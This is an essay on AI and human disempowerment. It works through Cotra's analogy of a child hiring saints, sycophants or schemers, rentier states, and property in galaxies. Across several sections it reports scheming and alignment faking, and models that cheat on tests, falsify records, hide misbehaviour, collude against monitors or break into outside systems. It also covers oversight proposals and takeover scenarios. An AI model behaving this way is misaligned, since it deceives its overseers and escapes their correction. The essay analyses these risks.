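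The comparison with horses depends on AI replacing people in most paid work, as the tractor replaced horses in ploughing. Narayanan doubts that it will. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, and people to keep the essential but hard-to-define work between those tasks. If he is right, people in 2040 will be more like the horses of 1880, which were still widely used for work, than the horses of 1950, which machines had largely replaced.

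### Votes, property and purchases

The standard objection to Leontief is that people have powers that horses lacked. In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee noted that people can own capital and vote. Companies also need people as customers. It is harder to say whether these protections would survive if nobody needed people's labour, because they have always existed alongside that need.

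Consumption is the weakest of them. People who lose their wages and have no other income can buy little, and companies can sell to the owners of AI, to governments and to one another. Property would help those who have it, since shares in AI companies might rise sharply. But the poorer half of American households own only about 2.5% of the country's household wealth, and even a large shareholder relies on somebody to enforce their ownership rights.

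The vote could do much more, because a majority without wages could tax the owners of AI and share out the proceeds. But governments have respected the vote partly because they needed taxpayers and soldiers, and because workers could strike. Some states funded by oil need their citizens' work much less and give them less say in government.

Pensioners are the best evidence that people don't immediately lose their rights when they stop being economically useful. In rich democracies most of them do no paid work, yet they keep their votes and property, and politicians court them. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and a government that wanted to take away pensioners' rights would need the help of officials and police, many of whom have elderly parents. If AI also did the work of officials and police, that obstacle would disappear. Law and habit would probably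 protect people's rights for years after their jobs were gone, while those rights became much easier to take away.

This makes the horse a better guide to control than electricity or steam, where people stay in charge by assumption. But horses were always under human control. The United States has around 7 million horses today, most of them for riding, racing and showing, and many live more comfortably than a carthorse did in 1900, because their owners enjoy having them. When tractors arrived, owners also decided whether to keep their horses or send them to slaughter, and the tractors had no part in the decision. In Leontief's comparison, workers take the horse's place and the people who own the machines take the farmer's. This explains how most of humanity could lose its bargaining power to a few people, but nothing in the comparison corresponds to AI that also makes the farmer's decisions.

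## The eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company

*Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) puts AI in the place of the person in charge, whereas Leontief's tractors put horses out of work without making any decisions. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked readers to imagine being an eight-year-old orphan whose parents have left them a company worth $1 trillion. The child has no trusted adult and has to hire one to run the company as chief executive, invest the fortune and act as a parent, choosing the child's school and home and deciding when to visit the dentist. The child can't see CVs or call former employers, so has to rely on an interview or work trial of their own design. A great many adults apply because so much money is on offer.

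Cotra sorts the applicants into saints, sycophants and schemers. Saints want to look after the child's long-term interests. Sycophants want to please the child now, or to satisfy the letter of an instruction, whatever happens later. Schemers want the company and its money for their own purposes.

### Why the work trial fails

The child could ask the applicants to explain their plans and hire the one whose plan makes the most sense to him. But an eight-year-old can't tell a good plan from a bad one that sounds good, so a sycophant may get the job with a plan that would ruin the company. A schemer can promise anything and do something else once hired. The child could instead demonstrate how he would make decisions and pick the adult who copies him best. He would then get somebody who runs the company as an eight-year-old would, or a schemer who copies him only until hired.

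A longer trial seems more promising. Several adults take turns running everything, and the child hires whoever leaves him happiest or richest. Cotra assumes that nobody can seize the company during this test, so the child never sees how the applicants behave when they can. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Holden Karnofsky, who published Cotra's post on his blog Cold Takes, compares this difficulty to King Lear's. Lear has to guess how his daughters will treat him once he has given up his power, but he can observe them only while he still has it.

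A saint may even do worse in the trial than the others. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Cotra pointed out that a saint will tell the child about a bad quarter, while sycophants and schemers will cover theirs up. The child may well conclude that the saint is the worst manager.

Suppose 100 adults apply, of whom 10 are saints, 30 are sycophants and 60 are schemers. If 90% of each kind pass the trial, a successful applicant still has a 10% chance of being a saint, so the child has learned nothing about anyone's motives. If only half the saints pass because they are honest about bad results, five of the 86 successful applicants are saints, and the chance falls to about 6%.

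### What each part stands for

| In the story | In AI development |
|---|---|
| The child | People training a system more capable than they are |
| The applicants | The many models that training could produce |
| The work trial | Scores for how a model behaves |
| Hiring | Training, which settles on a model that scores well |
| The company and the child's life | The economy, society and the long-run future |

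The first four rows come from Cotra. She doesn't say what the company represents, but she warns that models could end up making most of the important decisions, including what sort of civilisation to build across the galaxy.

Developers rely on behaviour because they can score what a model does far more easily than they can find out why. Cotra explains the problem with an invented object called a thneeb. All the thneebs in a neural network's training pictures have the same shape, and all are red. The network then has to choose between an object with that shape in another colour and a red object with a different shape. Most people would call the first one a thneeb, but the network would probably choose the red one. Recognising red was enough for a perfect score in training, so the network didn't need to learn the shape.

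She thinks motives could go wrong in the same way. A financial-advice model rewarded when its clients seem to be making money might become a sycophant and put them into a Ponzi scheme. Her example of a schemer is a model trained to design drugs. Early in training, learning more physics and chemistry nearly always improves its designs, so it comes to want that knowledge for its own sake. Later it works out that it is in training and that its trainers would change this aim if they noticed it. It then designs drugs as a saint would until they release it, and afterwards pursues physics even if people object.

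Developers have since observed some of this behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. That September, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that training o3 against covert behaviour had cut it from 13% of test runs to 0.4%, but had also made the model more likely to recognise when it was being tested. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment of current models as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly aimed at doing well in training and evaluations, which makes them more like sycophants than schemers.

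### Title without decisions

A schemer hired as manager can control the company without owning it. The child is still the owner and signs whatever the manager puts in front of him. But the manager writes the reports the child relies on to know how the company is doing, and hires the lawyers and accountants who might have contradicted them. Cotra expects that the child will soon have no say in practice. By the time he is old enough to realise his mistake, he may well be penniless and unable to reverse it.

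This analogy explains the loss of control over the future better than comparisons with bombs, electricity or horses. The child loses the power to decide, and because he can't check the reports, he also loses the chance to notice and correct his mistake. Nobody attacks him, and he gives the manager the job willingly because he needs help.

The prediction that the child will end up penniless is less helpful, because a schemer could keep him in luxury for decades at very little cost to the company. The prediction wrongly suggests that a bad choice would eventually make him poor, and that if he stayed rich he must have chosen well. A saint would also hold the same powers as a schemer, and until the saint hands them back, the child is in much the same position as Clara, the granddaughter with the trust. Cotra counts hiring a saint as success, so her story leaves out whether people would want even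 a benevolent AI to make their decisions.

One reader commented that a saint with an alien biology and culture could sincerely want to help the child but be slightly wrong about what is good for him, and that even a slight error could end in catastrophe. Such a saint doesn't fit neatly into any of Cotra's three categories.

### Applicants have motives before they apply

Cotra said in 2021 that the analogy wasn't perfect and was only meant to convey some intuitions. In the 80,000 Hours interview, she said the main difference is that the child chooses among finished adults, whereas developers start with a random model and repeatedly make small adjustments, so they may be able to steer it away from deception along the way. Redwood Research's general rule is that training selects a pattern of thought to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that gets it selected.

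Another reader of the 2021 post was optimistic because developers in effect raise the adults they hire, and could change the upbringing of one who was turning into a schemer. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that some people think of training as like raising a child. A child may occasionally get away with eating sweets in secret, but if his parents catch him most of the time, he learns that going behind people's backs doesn't work, and he may stay honest when he is old enough to fool them. Others think rewarding deception even once in 10,000 times would give deceptive models an advantage over honest ones.

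The difference can also make things worse than in the story, because bad training can turn a harmless model into a deceptive one, whereas a bad work trial only picks the wrong adult. Cotra gives the example of a model that cheats on the tests meant to check its code and also alters financial records to make its results look better. The developers discover and penalise the cheating but miss the altered records, so they have rewarded the subtler deception. The model might become more honest, or it might learn which kinds of deception people catch. When Cotra returned to 80,000 Hours two and a half years later, the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said that research had more or less confirmed her warning that models trained not to misbehave also learn to hide their misbehaviour.

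The story also makes schemers seem common because a fortune attracts dishonest applicants who already want money. That reason doesn't carry over to AI, since models don't apply to be trained. Cotra's separate reason for expecting schemers is that a great many possible aims would give a model cause to scheme, and only a few amount to wanting to help people. The optimists she describes doubt that models will have long-term aims, or think that a helpful and honest model is the easiest kind for training to find.

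That disagreement matters more than the design of the trial. If 90 of the 100 applicants were saints, and the trial passed only half of them but 90% of everybody else, 83% of those who passed would still be saints. Nobody can learn the real proportion from the analogy. Cotra said in 2023 that analogies were "just going to be really leaky", and that the field badly needed experiments to decide between such views.

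### A real heir's protections

A real child with a fortune would have a court-appointed guardian, who in many American states would have to file accounts and might have to post a bond. A company of this size would also have directors, auditors and regulators. If all of them failed, the child would still grow up and could sue. Jackie Coogan, who starred in Charlie Chaplin's *The Kid*, earned an estimated $3 million to $4 million as a child, and his mother and stepfather spent most of it. He sued them in 1938, at 23, and recovered about $126,000. The following year, California passed a law to protect child actors' earnings.

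Coogan got little of his money back, but he could at least go to a court that his stepfather didn't control. Cotra's child has no such court, which fits a future in which AI outperforms everyone, including judges. It fits the present less well, because people still run the courts and can hold an AI company accountable for breaking the law.

Coogan also became as capable as his parents just by getting older. Humanity can't count on catching up that way, because AI is improving much faster than people are, and waiting will probably widen the gap. Cotra's 2023 retelling is more misleading on this point than the original, because the child in it wants someone to keep the company safe until he can take over. Readers will assume the handover has a date, but nothing about AI guarantees one.

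In another respect, people are better off than the child. He has to hire somebody because he can't run a company, whereas people already run the world and could put off handing it to AI. The pessimists Cotra describes reply that companies and countries that use powerful AI will outcompete those that don't, so each will feel it has to use it too. This may be right, but it depends on competition between many owners, and her story has only one.

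### More than one manager

The child hires a single adult, but AI companies deploy many systems, which could monitor one another. Karnofsky includes this among his hopes in Cold Takes and explains each hope in terms of the child. The child might be able to read minds, as developers could if they learned to interpret a model's inner workings. He might limit what the manager knows or is allowed to do and still get the company run well. Or he might have the applicants criticise one another, so that he only needs to check simple facts. Karnofsky gave basic mind-reading roughly even odds of success if AI that can transform the world arrived in less than a decade. He had little sympathy for estimates of the chance of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%.

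He also describes how mutual criticism might fail. Adult A tells the child that adult B is deceiving him, and B denies it. Karnofsky isn't sure that an eight-year-old could tell who was right. The child probably could if A showed him a bank statement with money missing, but not if A and B were arguing about whether the company should have bought a competitor. A might also prefer to say nothing and share the company with B. The pessimists in Cotra's post similarly expect AI systems to cooperate with one another once they are collectively more powerful than people.

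Cotra stopped using the analogy when the 2023 interview turned to safeguards. She described an arrangement in which one model proposes actions and explains them, another earns rewards for finding flaws in the proposals, and a third carries them out. People would reward proposals that made sense to them, rather than results that looked good. They might review only one in 10,000 proposals, which she thought would be enough to teach the system what they wanted. The arrangement would rule out good ideas that people couldn't understand, so competitors might be tempted to skip it. The analogy can't show how large that loss would be.

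### Three days of world output

The inheritance is also far too small. Voronoi's *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, based on projections by the International Monetary Fund, puts world output this year at $123.6 trillion. A trillion dollars is 0.8% of that, or about what the world produces in three days.

Even this makes the company look too important, because it compares the company's whole value with a single year's output. Suppose world output stayed at $123.6 trillion a year forever, and investors discounted future income at 5% a year. All future output would then be worth nearly $2,500 trillion today ($123.6 trillion divided by 0.05), and the child's company would be worth 0.04% of that. Several real companies are worth more than $1 trillion. If a crook took over one of them, its shareholders could lose a lot of money, but most other people's lives would change little.

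Cotra shows who makes the decisions through small details, such as the manager choosing where the child lives and goes to school. Making the company 2,500 times larger wouldn't have made this any clearer.

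## Owning galaxies

Other writers have described an inheritance far larger than Cotra's company, one that includes every star that people or their machines could ever reach. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known early estimate of its value in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He reasoned that stars are already wasting their energy on empty space. An advanced civilisation could use that energy to support people with worthwhile lives, so with every year of delay, fewer such people ever get to live.

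Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars and that each could support 10 billion people. That makes 10²³ people alive at once, or roughly 12 trillion times today's population. He estimated that about 100 trillion potential lives are lost for every second that colonization is delayed.

He concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though this looks like an argument for hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is 10 million years. For someone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

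The paper called the universe's usable energy "our great common endowment", and Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* called everything within reach humanity's "cosmic endowment". An endowment is usually money that a donor gives to a university or charity and that trustees manage. The word suggests that galaxies already belong to humanity, though nobody has given them to us and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim even the moon. Bostrom's estimate also leaves out who manages the endowment, since the total is the same whether those 10²³ people govern themselves or live contentedly under an AI that makes every decision for them.

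### Half a galaxy each

Because space is expanding, the most distant galaxies are receding too fast for anything leaving Earth today to reach them. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg estimated how many galaxies self-copying probes could still reach. The last column below divides their estimates among 8.3 billion people.

| Speed of the probes | Galaxies within reach | Each person's share |
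|---|---|---|
| 50% of the speed of light | 116 million | One galaxy between 72 people |
| 80% | 762 million | One between 11 |
| 99% | 4.1 billion | One between two |

Bostrom's 2014 book puts about 2 × 10²⁰ stars within reach at the highest travel speed covered, or 24 billion for every person alive. The Milky Way alone has almost 50 stars per person, based on the figure of 400 billion stars in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*.

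An owner who visited one of her 24 billion stars every day would need 66 million years to see them all. People's feelings don't grow in proportion to such numbers. In a 1993 study by William Desvousges and colleagues, people offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, and $88 to save 200,000. To help readers grasp the scale, Bostrom used one tear of joy to represent all the happiness in a life. The tears of everyone who could live would fill the oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. Readers can picture an ocean, but that many millennia are as hard to imagine as 24 billion stars.

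It is also unclear what anyone would do with so much. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks, "What exactly are you going to do with the Andromeda galaxy?" A commenter on the LessWrong post *On Owning Galaxies* writes, "I don't even want a very big house."

In response, one of Mowshowitz's readers gave a decent reason to care about the size of a share, if anyone does live for billions of years. Suppose twenty people took 99% of the universe, leaving everyone else enough energy to live for only 100 billion years instead of 10 trillion. Both sound like forever today, but the people who ran out of energy at the earlier date would find it as unfair as freezing to death because the rich had taken all the firewood.

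### What today's wealth might buy

In December 2024, the writer Rudolf Laine argued in *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition* that money will matter more after AGI. Today, money doesn't easily buy talent. Jeff Bezos started Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk started SpaceX and had more money for most of the years that followed, yet SpaceX pulled far ahead. Once the best engineer is an AI, anyone who can pay for the chips can run a thousand copies of it, and people who start without money lose their main way of catching up.

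In Astral Codex Ten's summary of the argument, everyone would also have equally good AI investment advice, so fortunes would grow at the same rate and keep the same ranking. Laine imagined people in the future owing their importance to an uncle who had worked at OpenAI. He worried less about poverty than about a society in which hardly anyone could change anything.

A year later, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a fuller economic case in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality keeps growing unless wars, spendthrift heirs or redistribution interrupt it. They think he was wrong about the past, because capital has needed workers. Extra hammers are of little use without people to use them, so accumulating capital has lowered the return on it and raised wages. They expect advanced AI to remove this check on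 inequality. Their conclusion depends on six premises.

| Premise | Their reason |
|---|---|
| Machines can replace workers throughout the economy | Robots would stay useful as they multiply, so their owners would receive nearly all income |
| Wealth starts out concentrated | The richest 1% of American households own 54% of household stock holdings, and the poorer half own 1% |
| Some people keep saving more than others | The rich have usually saved a larger part of their income |
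| The rich keep earning higher returns | Many fast-growing companies are private and closed to small investors |
| Nothing breaks up large fortunes | Trusts, longer lives and a more stable world would protect them |
| Governments don't redistribute on a large scale | Owners can move capital to countries that tax it less |

If all six hold, the people who were richest at the transition and saved the most, or their heirs, end up owning almost everything. Small differences in returns are enough. If one family earns 20% a year and an equally rich family earns 15%, the first is about eight times richer after 50 years and 70 times richer after a century. In Patel's summary of the essay, the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors end up "controlling all the galaxies". He and Trammell propose a steep worldwide tax on capital as a remedy.

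Mowshowitz agrees that the conclusion follows, but only with several more premises that Trammell and Patel leave implicit. The universe has to go on supporting human life. People have to remain the main owners of capital and make sensible investment decisions when AI can outthink them. Everybody has to respect private property forever, no matter how much one person owns. The tax also requires a human government able to make the owners pay.

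If people did control such a government, Mowshowitz expects that they would redistribute a great deal, and a very small tax would make everyone rich. If they didn't, taxes would not be their main problem. Trammell and Patel do say they only want to explore what follows from Piketty's model, and they briefly consider whether voters could keep their power once nobody needs their work. But most of their essay assumes that people are still in charge.

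### Landowners in the Industrial Revolution

Beren Millidge doubts that people could keep control by owning capital, even if the transition to advanced AI were peaceful and the law survived. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats dominated politics and owned most of the land, then the main form of capital. They should have been in an ideal position to profit from factories and railways, but within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players at best.

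Millidge's explanation is partly about investment. The new fortunes came from new kinds of capital, often in firms that hadn't existed before, and nobody can buy a slice of every new firm in advance. Founders also know more than their investors and keep some of the gains. If people owned everything at first and lost 1% of their share to AI systems in each round of growth, they would own half after 69 rounds. If they lost half their share each time, which Millidge thinks is closer to what has happened to incumbents in the past, they would own less than 1% after seven rounds.

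This arithmetic assumes that people never regain any of what they lose. If people lost 1% of their holdings in every round, but a government took 9% of the AI systems' holdings and gave it to them, their share would stay at 90% indefinitely. But someone would have to make the AI systems hand over those holdings.

Millidge also argues that investors rarely run what they own. Managers know the business and spend all day on it, while a shareholder with a stake in 500 companies can do little more than stop the worst abuses. AI managers would be faster and better informed than human ones, so people could lose practical control, as Cotra's child does, long before they lost their shares. Millidge still expects that most people could become far richer than today while their part of the economy shrinks towards zero.

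The aristocrats' later history supports this distinction. The Duke of Westminster's family still owns large parts of Mayfair and Belgravia and is worth billions of pounds, but the House of Lords lost its veto over most legislation in 1911. The comparison is too optimistic in one respect, because British aristocrats lost power to other people, who were subject to the same courts and largely respected their titles to land.

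### AI that follows its specification

*On Owning Galaxies* takes a harsher view of property, and Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied to it in the comments. AI companies publish specifications, documents that set out how their models should behave. Alexander thought future AI might be aligned in the sense of following its specification in the spirit the company intended, which he believed current models partly do. The specification would probably tell it to serve users well, obey national law and defer to a corporate board, much as a company would instruct a good remote worker. He doubted anyone would have time to replace this approach before superintelligence arrived. Present institutions would then develop into future ones, and money could keep its value. He offered this as one possibility among many.

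Another commenter replied that models cheat on programming tasks, so they can't have absorbed the specification. Someone else pointed out that training rewards that kind of cheating, and that models otherwise mostly follow the document. Even if that is right, models learn what training rewards when it conflicts with the document, which is a poor foundation for property rights that have to last millions of years. OpenAI's models have since broken into Hugging Face, which no specification called for.

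The commenters also argued about who would control the document. One thought that Sam Altman could put loyal people in the important jobs, as Stalin did. Alexander answered that OpenAI's last two or three alignment teams had criticised Altman, quit and founded competitors. He asked how easily the head of a hospital could get the staff to poison the 1% of patients he disliked. The comparison is a good reason to doubt a conspiracy today, but it relies on doctors and nurses who would refuse, and a company whose AI did most of the work would have fewer such people. Another commenter suggested that a whole company might serve itself at everyone else's expense and lie about what its models were following.

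The post objects that the specification suits chatbots and has little to offer a superintelligence. OpenAI's version tells models not to enforce the law, which the post argues contradicts the idea that they would uphold property rights. The contradiction isn't complete, because a model can obey the law without enforcing it. But a model that never steals doesn't stop anyone else from stealing, so you would still need something else to protect your property.

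Alexander pointed to one ending of the *AI 2027* scenario as a fuller account of what he had in mind. Money still exists in that ending, and some investors become trillionaires, but all of them rank below the few people who control the AI. His reply therefore gives some support to the idea that today's shares might still be worth something, but very little to the idea that shareholders would be in charge.

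### Who enforces the title?

*On Owning Galaxies* describes property rights as entries in government databases that someone must have the power to enforce. It gives the example of a chief executive who has secretly made a superintelligence loyal to himself. The board could show him a document proving its right to dismiss him, but he would have no reason to leave, and a misaligned AI would have no more reason to respect the document.

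One commenter objected that property can exist without a state, as it does among territorial animals. The biologist John Maynard Smith used a simple game to show that animals that fight for what they hold and yield what others hold can outcompete both those that always fight and those that always yield. Suppose two equally strong animals would each gain 10 points from holding a territory and lose 20 from losing a fight. An intruder that attacks the owner has an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 20, an average loss of 5, so it does better to walk away. If the intruder is so strong that it wins 99% of fights, attacking brings an average gain of 9.7. The strategy protects owners who can hurt an intruder, which people probably couldn't do to a superintelligence.

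Guive Assadi has a different reason for thinking that AI might respect human property. In *The case for AI property rights*, he proposes letting AI systems own things too, so that they have something to lose. If they seized people's property, each AI would have to fear losing its own next. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he adds that theft would undermine a system the AIs had come to rely on. Salib and Goldstein (2026) also want AI systems to be able to make contracts and hold property. They argue that without such rights, people and AI would each do best by permanently disempowering or destroying the other.

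The proposal could make open conflict less likely, but property systems have often survived when one group was robbed. In 1290 Edward I expelled the Jews from England and took their houses, and Christian landowners went on buying and selling land as before. AI systems could do the same to people if they could reliably tell human property from their own. Mowshowitz also expects that AI systems with property rights would end up with nearly all the capital because they would be the best investors, so people might lose control even if they kept what they had.

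A reader of Astral Codex Ten doubted that today's investors have much to gain. Their reasoning was that if the present political order lasts, citizens can vote themselves a share of the wealth, and if it collapses, there is no reason to expect anyone to respect property. But property can outlast democracy when the new rulers find it useful, although owners then keep it only as long as those rulers allow. After the 1973 coup, Chile's dictatorship abolished free elections and returned many nationalised firms and farms to their former owners.

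Distance makes the problem worse. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light-years away, so a government that sent a tax demand there would wait at least 5 million years for a reply. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if somebody conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, too late for any central authority to step in. As a solution, the paper considers surveillance by a superintelligent AI on the probes. Every owner would then depend on that AI, and people on Earth would have to choose its rules before launch, because they could hardly change them afterwards.

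### Dividing and deciding

Ownership can mean control as well as income. One commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* defended the estate language because people want different things, and property gives each of them room to pursue their own. On this view, a future in which ordinary people direct galaxy-sized resources is a reasonable description of humanity not being disempowered. This is the most attractive use of the comparison. But the same commenter wanted rules about what owners could do with their galaxies, and another gave the example of an owner running simulations of torture. Whoever wrote and enforced those rules would have more control than any owner.

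Talk of shares draws attention away from that authority and towards the size of each share. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026), for example, discusses labour's share of income and the case for taxing capital. These are sensible questions if a human government will still exist to collect the tax.

Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026) makes fun of well-paid people in Silicon Valley who fear they have only a few years left to get rich. Scott Alexander writes that Dario Amodei has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so at worst these people will own a moon in one of his galaxies. The joke works because a moon is already more than anyone needs. Some readers asked what would happen if Amodei broke his promise, and presumably nobody could make him keep it.

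Alexander's earlier essay shows that people can lose control of the future even when measured inequality is low. In one of his scenarios, the rich leave everyone else on Earth and fill the galaxy with descendants designed to their specifications. After a few thousand years, the people on Earth are a tiny minority. He grants that we might regret losing control of the future this way, but notes that inequality would probably be very low, since the descendants would have little reason to differ in wealth.

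An equal division could hide the same loss. Suppose everyone received half a galaxy, but an AI that nobody could overrule kept the register of who owned what. The AI could reassign every star the next day. If instead a few heirs owned nearly everything while voters could still tax them and replace the government, most people would own much less but have far more control.

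## States that live on oil

Voters can tax the owners of AI only while their government still has to respond to voters. Oil states offer some evidence about how long that lasts, because a government with enough oil can fund itself without relying much on its people's work. Political scientists call such countries rentier states, a rent being income from controlling something scarce, such as an oilfield.

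### How oil income weakens citizens

A government without oil gets most of its money from taxes. This gives it a selfish reason to build schools and roads, because people with skills and a way to get to work earn more and pay more tax. It also has to avoid angering so many people that they strike or stop paying. Once oil covers the budget, a new school is mainly an expense. The government can lower taxes, which removes a common cause of protest, and use the oil money to buy off or police anyone who still complains.

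People in that position have lost bargaining power, meaning what they can get by threatening to withhold something that others need. Suppose a government takes in $10 billion a year, $9 billion of it from taxes on work. A strike that stops half the country's work costs the government $4.5 billion a year, so it will probably negotiate. If $9 billion comes from oil instead and only $1 billion from taxes on work, the same strike costs it $500 million a year, and it can wait, as long as the oil workers don't join.

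*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reports one of the few experiments on this, conducted among 1,863 villagers in the Blora district of Indonesia. A treatment about taxation led villagers to monitor public officials more, while a treatment about windfalls did not. This supports one step of the argument, that people watch a government more closely when they think they are paying for it.

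Equatorial Guinea fits the whole account. According to figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, it had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, yet 109 of every 1,000 children still died young in 2010, down from 263 in 1971. President Teodoro Obiang's small circle kept the oil money. Oman, also an autocracy, had about the same income per person, but its child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 to 9.

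A government that doesn't need its people's work may neglect them or look after them. Eibl and Hertog think autocrats provide welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan, for example, spent his first years in power fighting rebels in the southern province of Dhofar. His government built hospitals and schools, but Omanis could not vote him out.

### Norway's fund

Norway has so far escaped the resource curse. Oil companies pay a marginal tax rate of 78%, and the state owns stakes in many fields and 67% of the energy company Equinor, according to Norsk Petroleum's *The government's revenues* (2025). The Norwegian Ministry of Energy's *Revised national budget 2026* (2026) puts the state's net income from petroleum in 2026 at 686 billion kroner.

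The state saves this money in a fund that held 22.014 trillion kroner, or about $2.35 trillion, on 30 September (Habertürk, *Norveç Varlık Fonu 30 milyar dolar kaybetti*, 2026). Norway has 5.6 million people (Observer, *Norway Oil Fund CEO Nicolai Tangen Pushes Back on Tech Caps*, 2026), so the fund holds roughly $420,000 per person.

Norwegians cannot withdraw their share of the country's oil fund, and they have a say in it only as voters. The finance ministry helps set the limits on how the fund invests, and parliament decides how much the government may spend. Solsvik (2026), in *Norway raises oil gas revenue forecast to 78 billion for 2026*, reports that the government planned to take out 579 billion kroner in 2026, about 2.6% of the fund. But the government was unpopular and needed the votes of opposition parties that hoped to change its priorities.

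### How strong is the evidence?

Ross concludes that oil helps autocrats stay in power. Between 1960 and 1979, countries with and without oil were equally likely to become democracies, but after 1979 those without it were almost three times as likely to do so as those with it. He attributes the change to the nationalisation of many countries' oil industries in the 1970s, which let governments collect money that foreign companies had previously taken. A meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil had a negative effect on democracy.

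The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed in 2011. Using data going back to 1800, they found that when a country's oil wealth rose or fell, its level of democracy didn't change in response. Ross and a co-author replied that the result disappears once the years after 1980 are treated separately. Others found that a critical part of Haber and Menaldo's analysis left out 51 autocracies, including all the oil-rich ones that had never become democratic. Ross takes more seriously the objection that oil also makes countries richer, which may help democracy enough to offset some of the harm.

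Researchers still disagree about whether a political resource curse exists, according to Schmoll and Swenson's *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*. In *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026), they examine Guyana, where ExxonMobil found vast offshore oil deposits in 2015. Five years later, the governing party lost an election and refused for five months to hand over power. The same party had also refused to accept defeat in 1997 and 2001, long before the discovery. Swenson and Schmoll blame winner-take-all elections in an ethnically divided country. Guyana is only one country, early in its boom, so it can't disprove a pattern averaged over decades, but it shows how easily people can blame oil for problems that predate it.

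Evidence that oil damages existing democracies is weaker. In *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, the economists Masi and Ricciuti compared 12 countries that had an oil shock with weighted combinations of similar countries that hadn't. Most of the 12 became less democratic in the long run, but those that were highly democratic beforehand did not. This matters for AI because the United States and several other countries where AI companies are based were already democracies when the technology arrived.

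### AI in the place of oil

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI able to replace most workers would give governments and companies the incentives of a rentier state. Like oil, such AI takes a lot of capital to obtain, and the few organisations that controlled it could grow rich without needing many people.

The chain begins when companies stop hiring for entry-level jobs and then lay off increasingly senior staff, which *The Intelligence Curse* calls "pyramid replacement". People who lose their wages also stop paying income tax, so governments turn to taxes on AI companies and businesses that use AI. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest watching for the revenue mix to become more like that of Norway or Saudi Arabia. By their figures, oil provides about 30% of revenue in Norway and 75%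 in Saudi Arabia.

Governments would then have little financial reason to educate people, and people could no longer gain anything by threatening to strike or change jobs. As an example of what workers could lose, Drago and Laine point to Silicon Valley companies that do their employees' laundry. The service earns the companies nothing directly, but it might keep someone from leaving for a competitor.

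A common reply is that people will always want a human for some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine accept that parents may well want human teachers, but ask who would pay for the schools. Governments could tax AI companies to fund schools or give everyone a basic income, but Drago and Laine think a country that did this might fall behind its competitors.

Some of their evidence is poorly chosen. They cite the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has extreme poverty despite an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals. But minerals still in the ground provide no revenue, and Ross found that petroleum is the only resource that studies consistently link to less democracy. Their claim that rentier states have "no incentive" to invest in people is also too strong, as Oman shows.

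### The same conclusion without oil

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument that doesn't depend on the resource curse being real, since it mentions rentier states only as an illustration. It argues that institutions serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions have always needed people to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society where it didn't hold.

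They apply this to the economy first. Wages make up around 60% of American output and consumer spending around 70%, so companies mostly pay people to make things that people want. If AI did the work, people would receive less of the money, and companies would have less reason to produce what people need.

In culture, ideas have always needed people to spread them. A belief that ruined the community holding it tended to disappear with that community. If AI systems also wrote, recommended and passed on ideas, a harmful idea could outlast the people it harmed. This is the paper's most speculative argument, because AI systems still produce most of their work for human audiences.

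The argument about the state resembles Drago and Laine's but goes beyond taxes. As with pensioners' rights, a government that wants to mistreat people needs officials and soldiers to carry out its orders. AI would remove that restraint even if the government's income stayed the same.

All of this could happen without an AI system seizing power or disobeying anyone. Competition pushes companies and governments to use AI, as Cotra's pessimists also argue, and to drop the human checks that slow it down. The changes also reinforce one another, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit lobbying against limits. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

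People with loyal AI advisers might notice what was happening and organise against it. The paper itself recommends developing AI delegates to argue for people's interests, but people would then rely on AI even to find out whether they still had any influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. That assumption may be wrong, since mass unemployment might cause enough unrest or loss of demand to stop companies building data centres.

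### Where AI differs from oil

An oil state still needs some of its people. In the autumn of 1978, Iranian oil workers went on strike and cut production by more than two-thirds. The shah left the country in January, and his government fell in February after the army declared itself neutral. If obedient AI had run the wells and the army, the shah might have kept control of both. Drago and Laine make this point about soldiers and officials in general, and it is their main reason for expecting AI to weaken people more than oil has.

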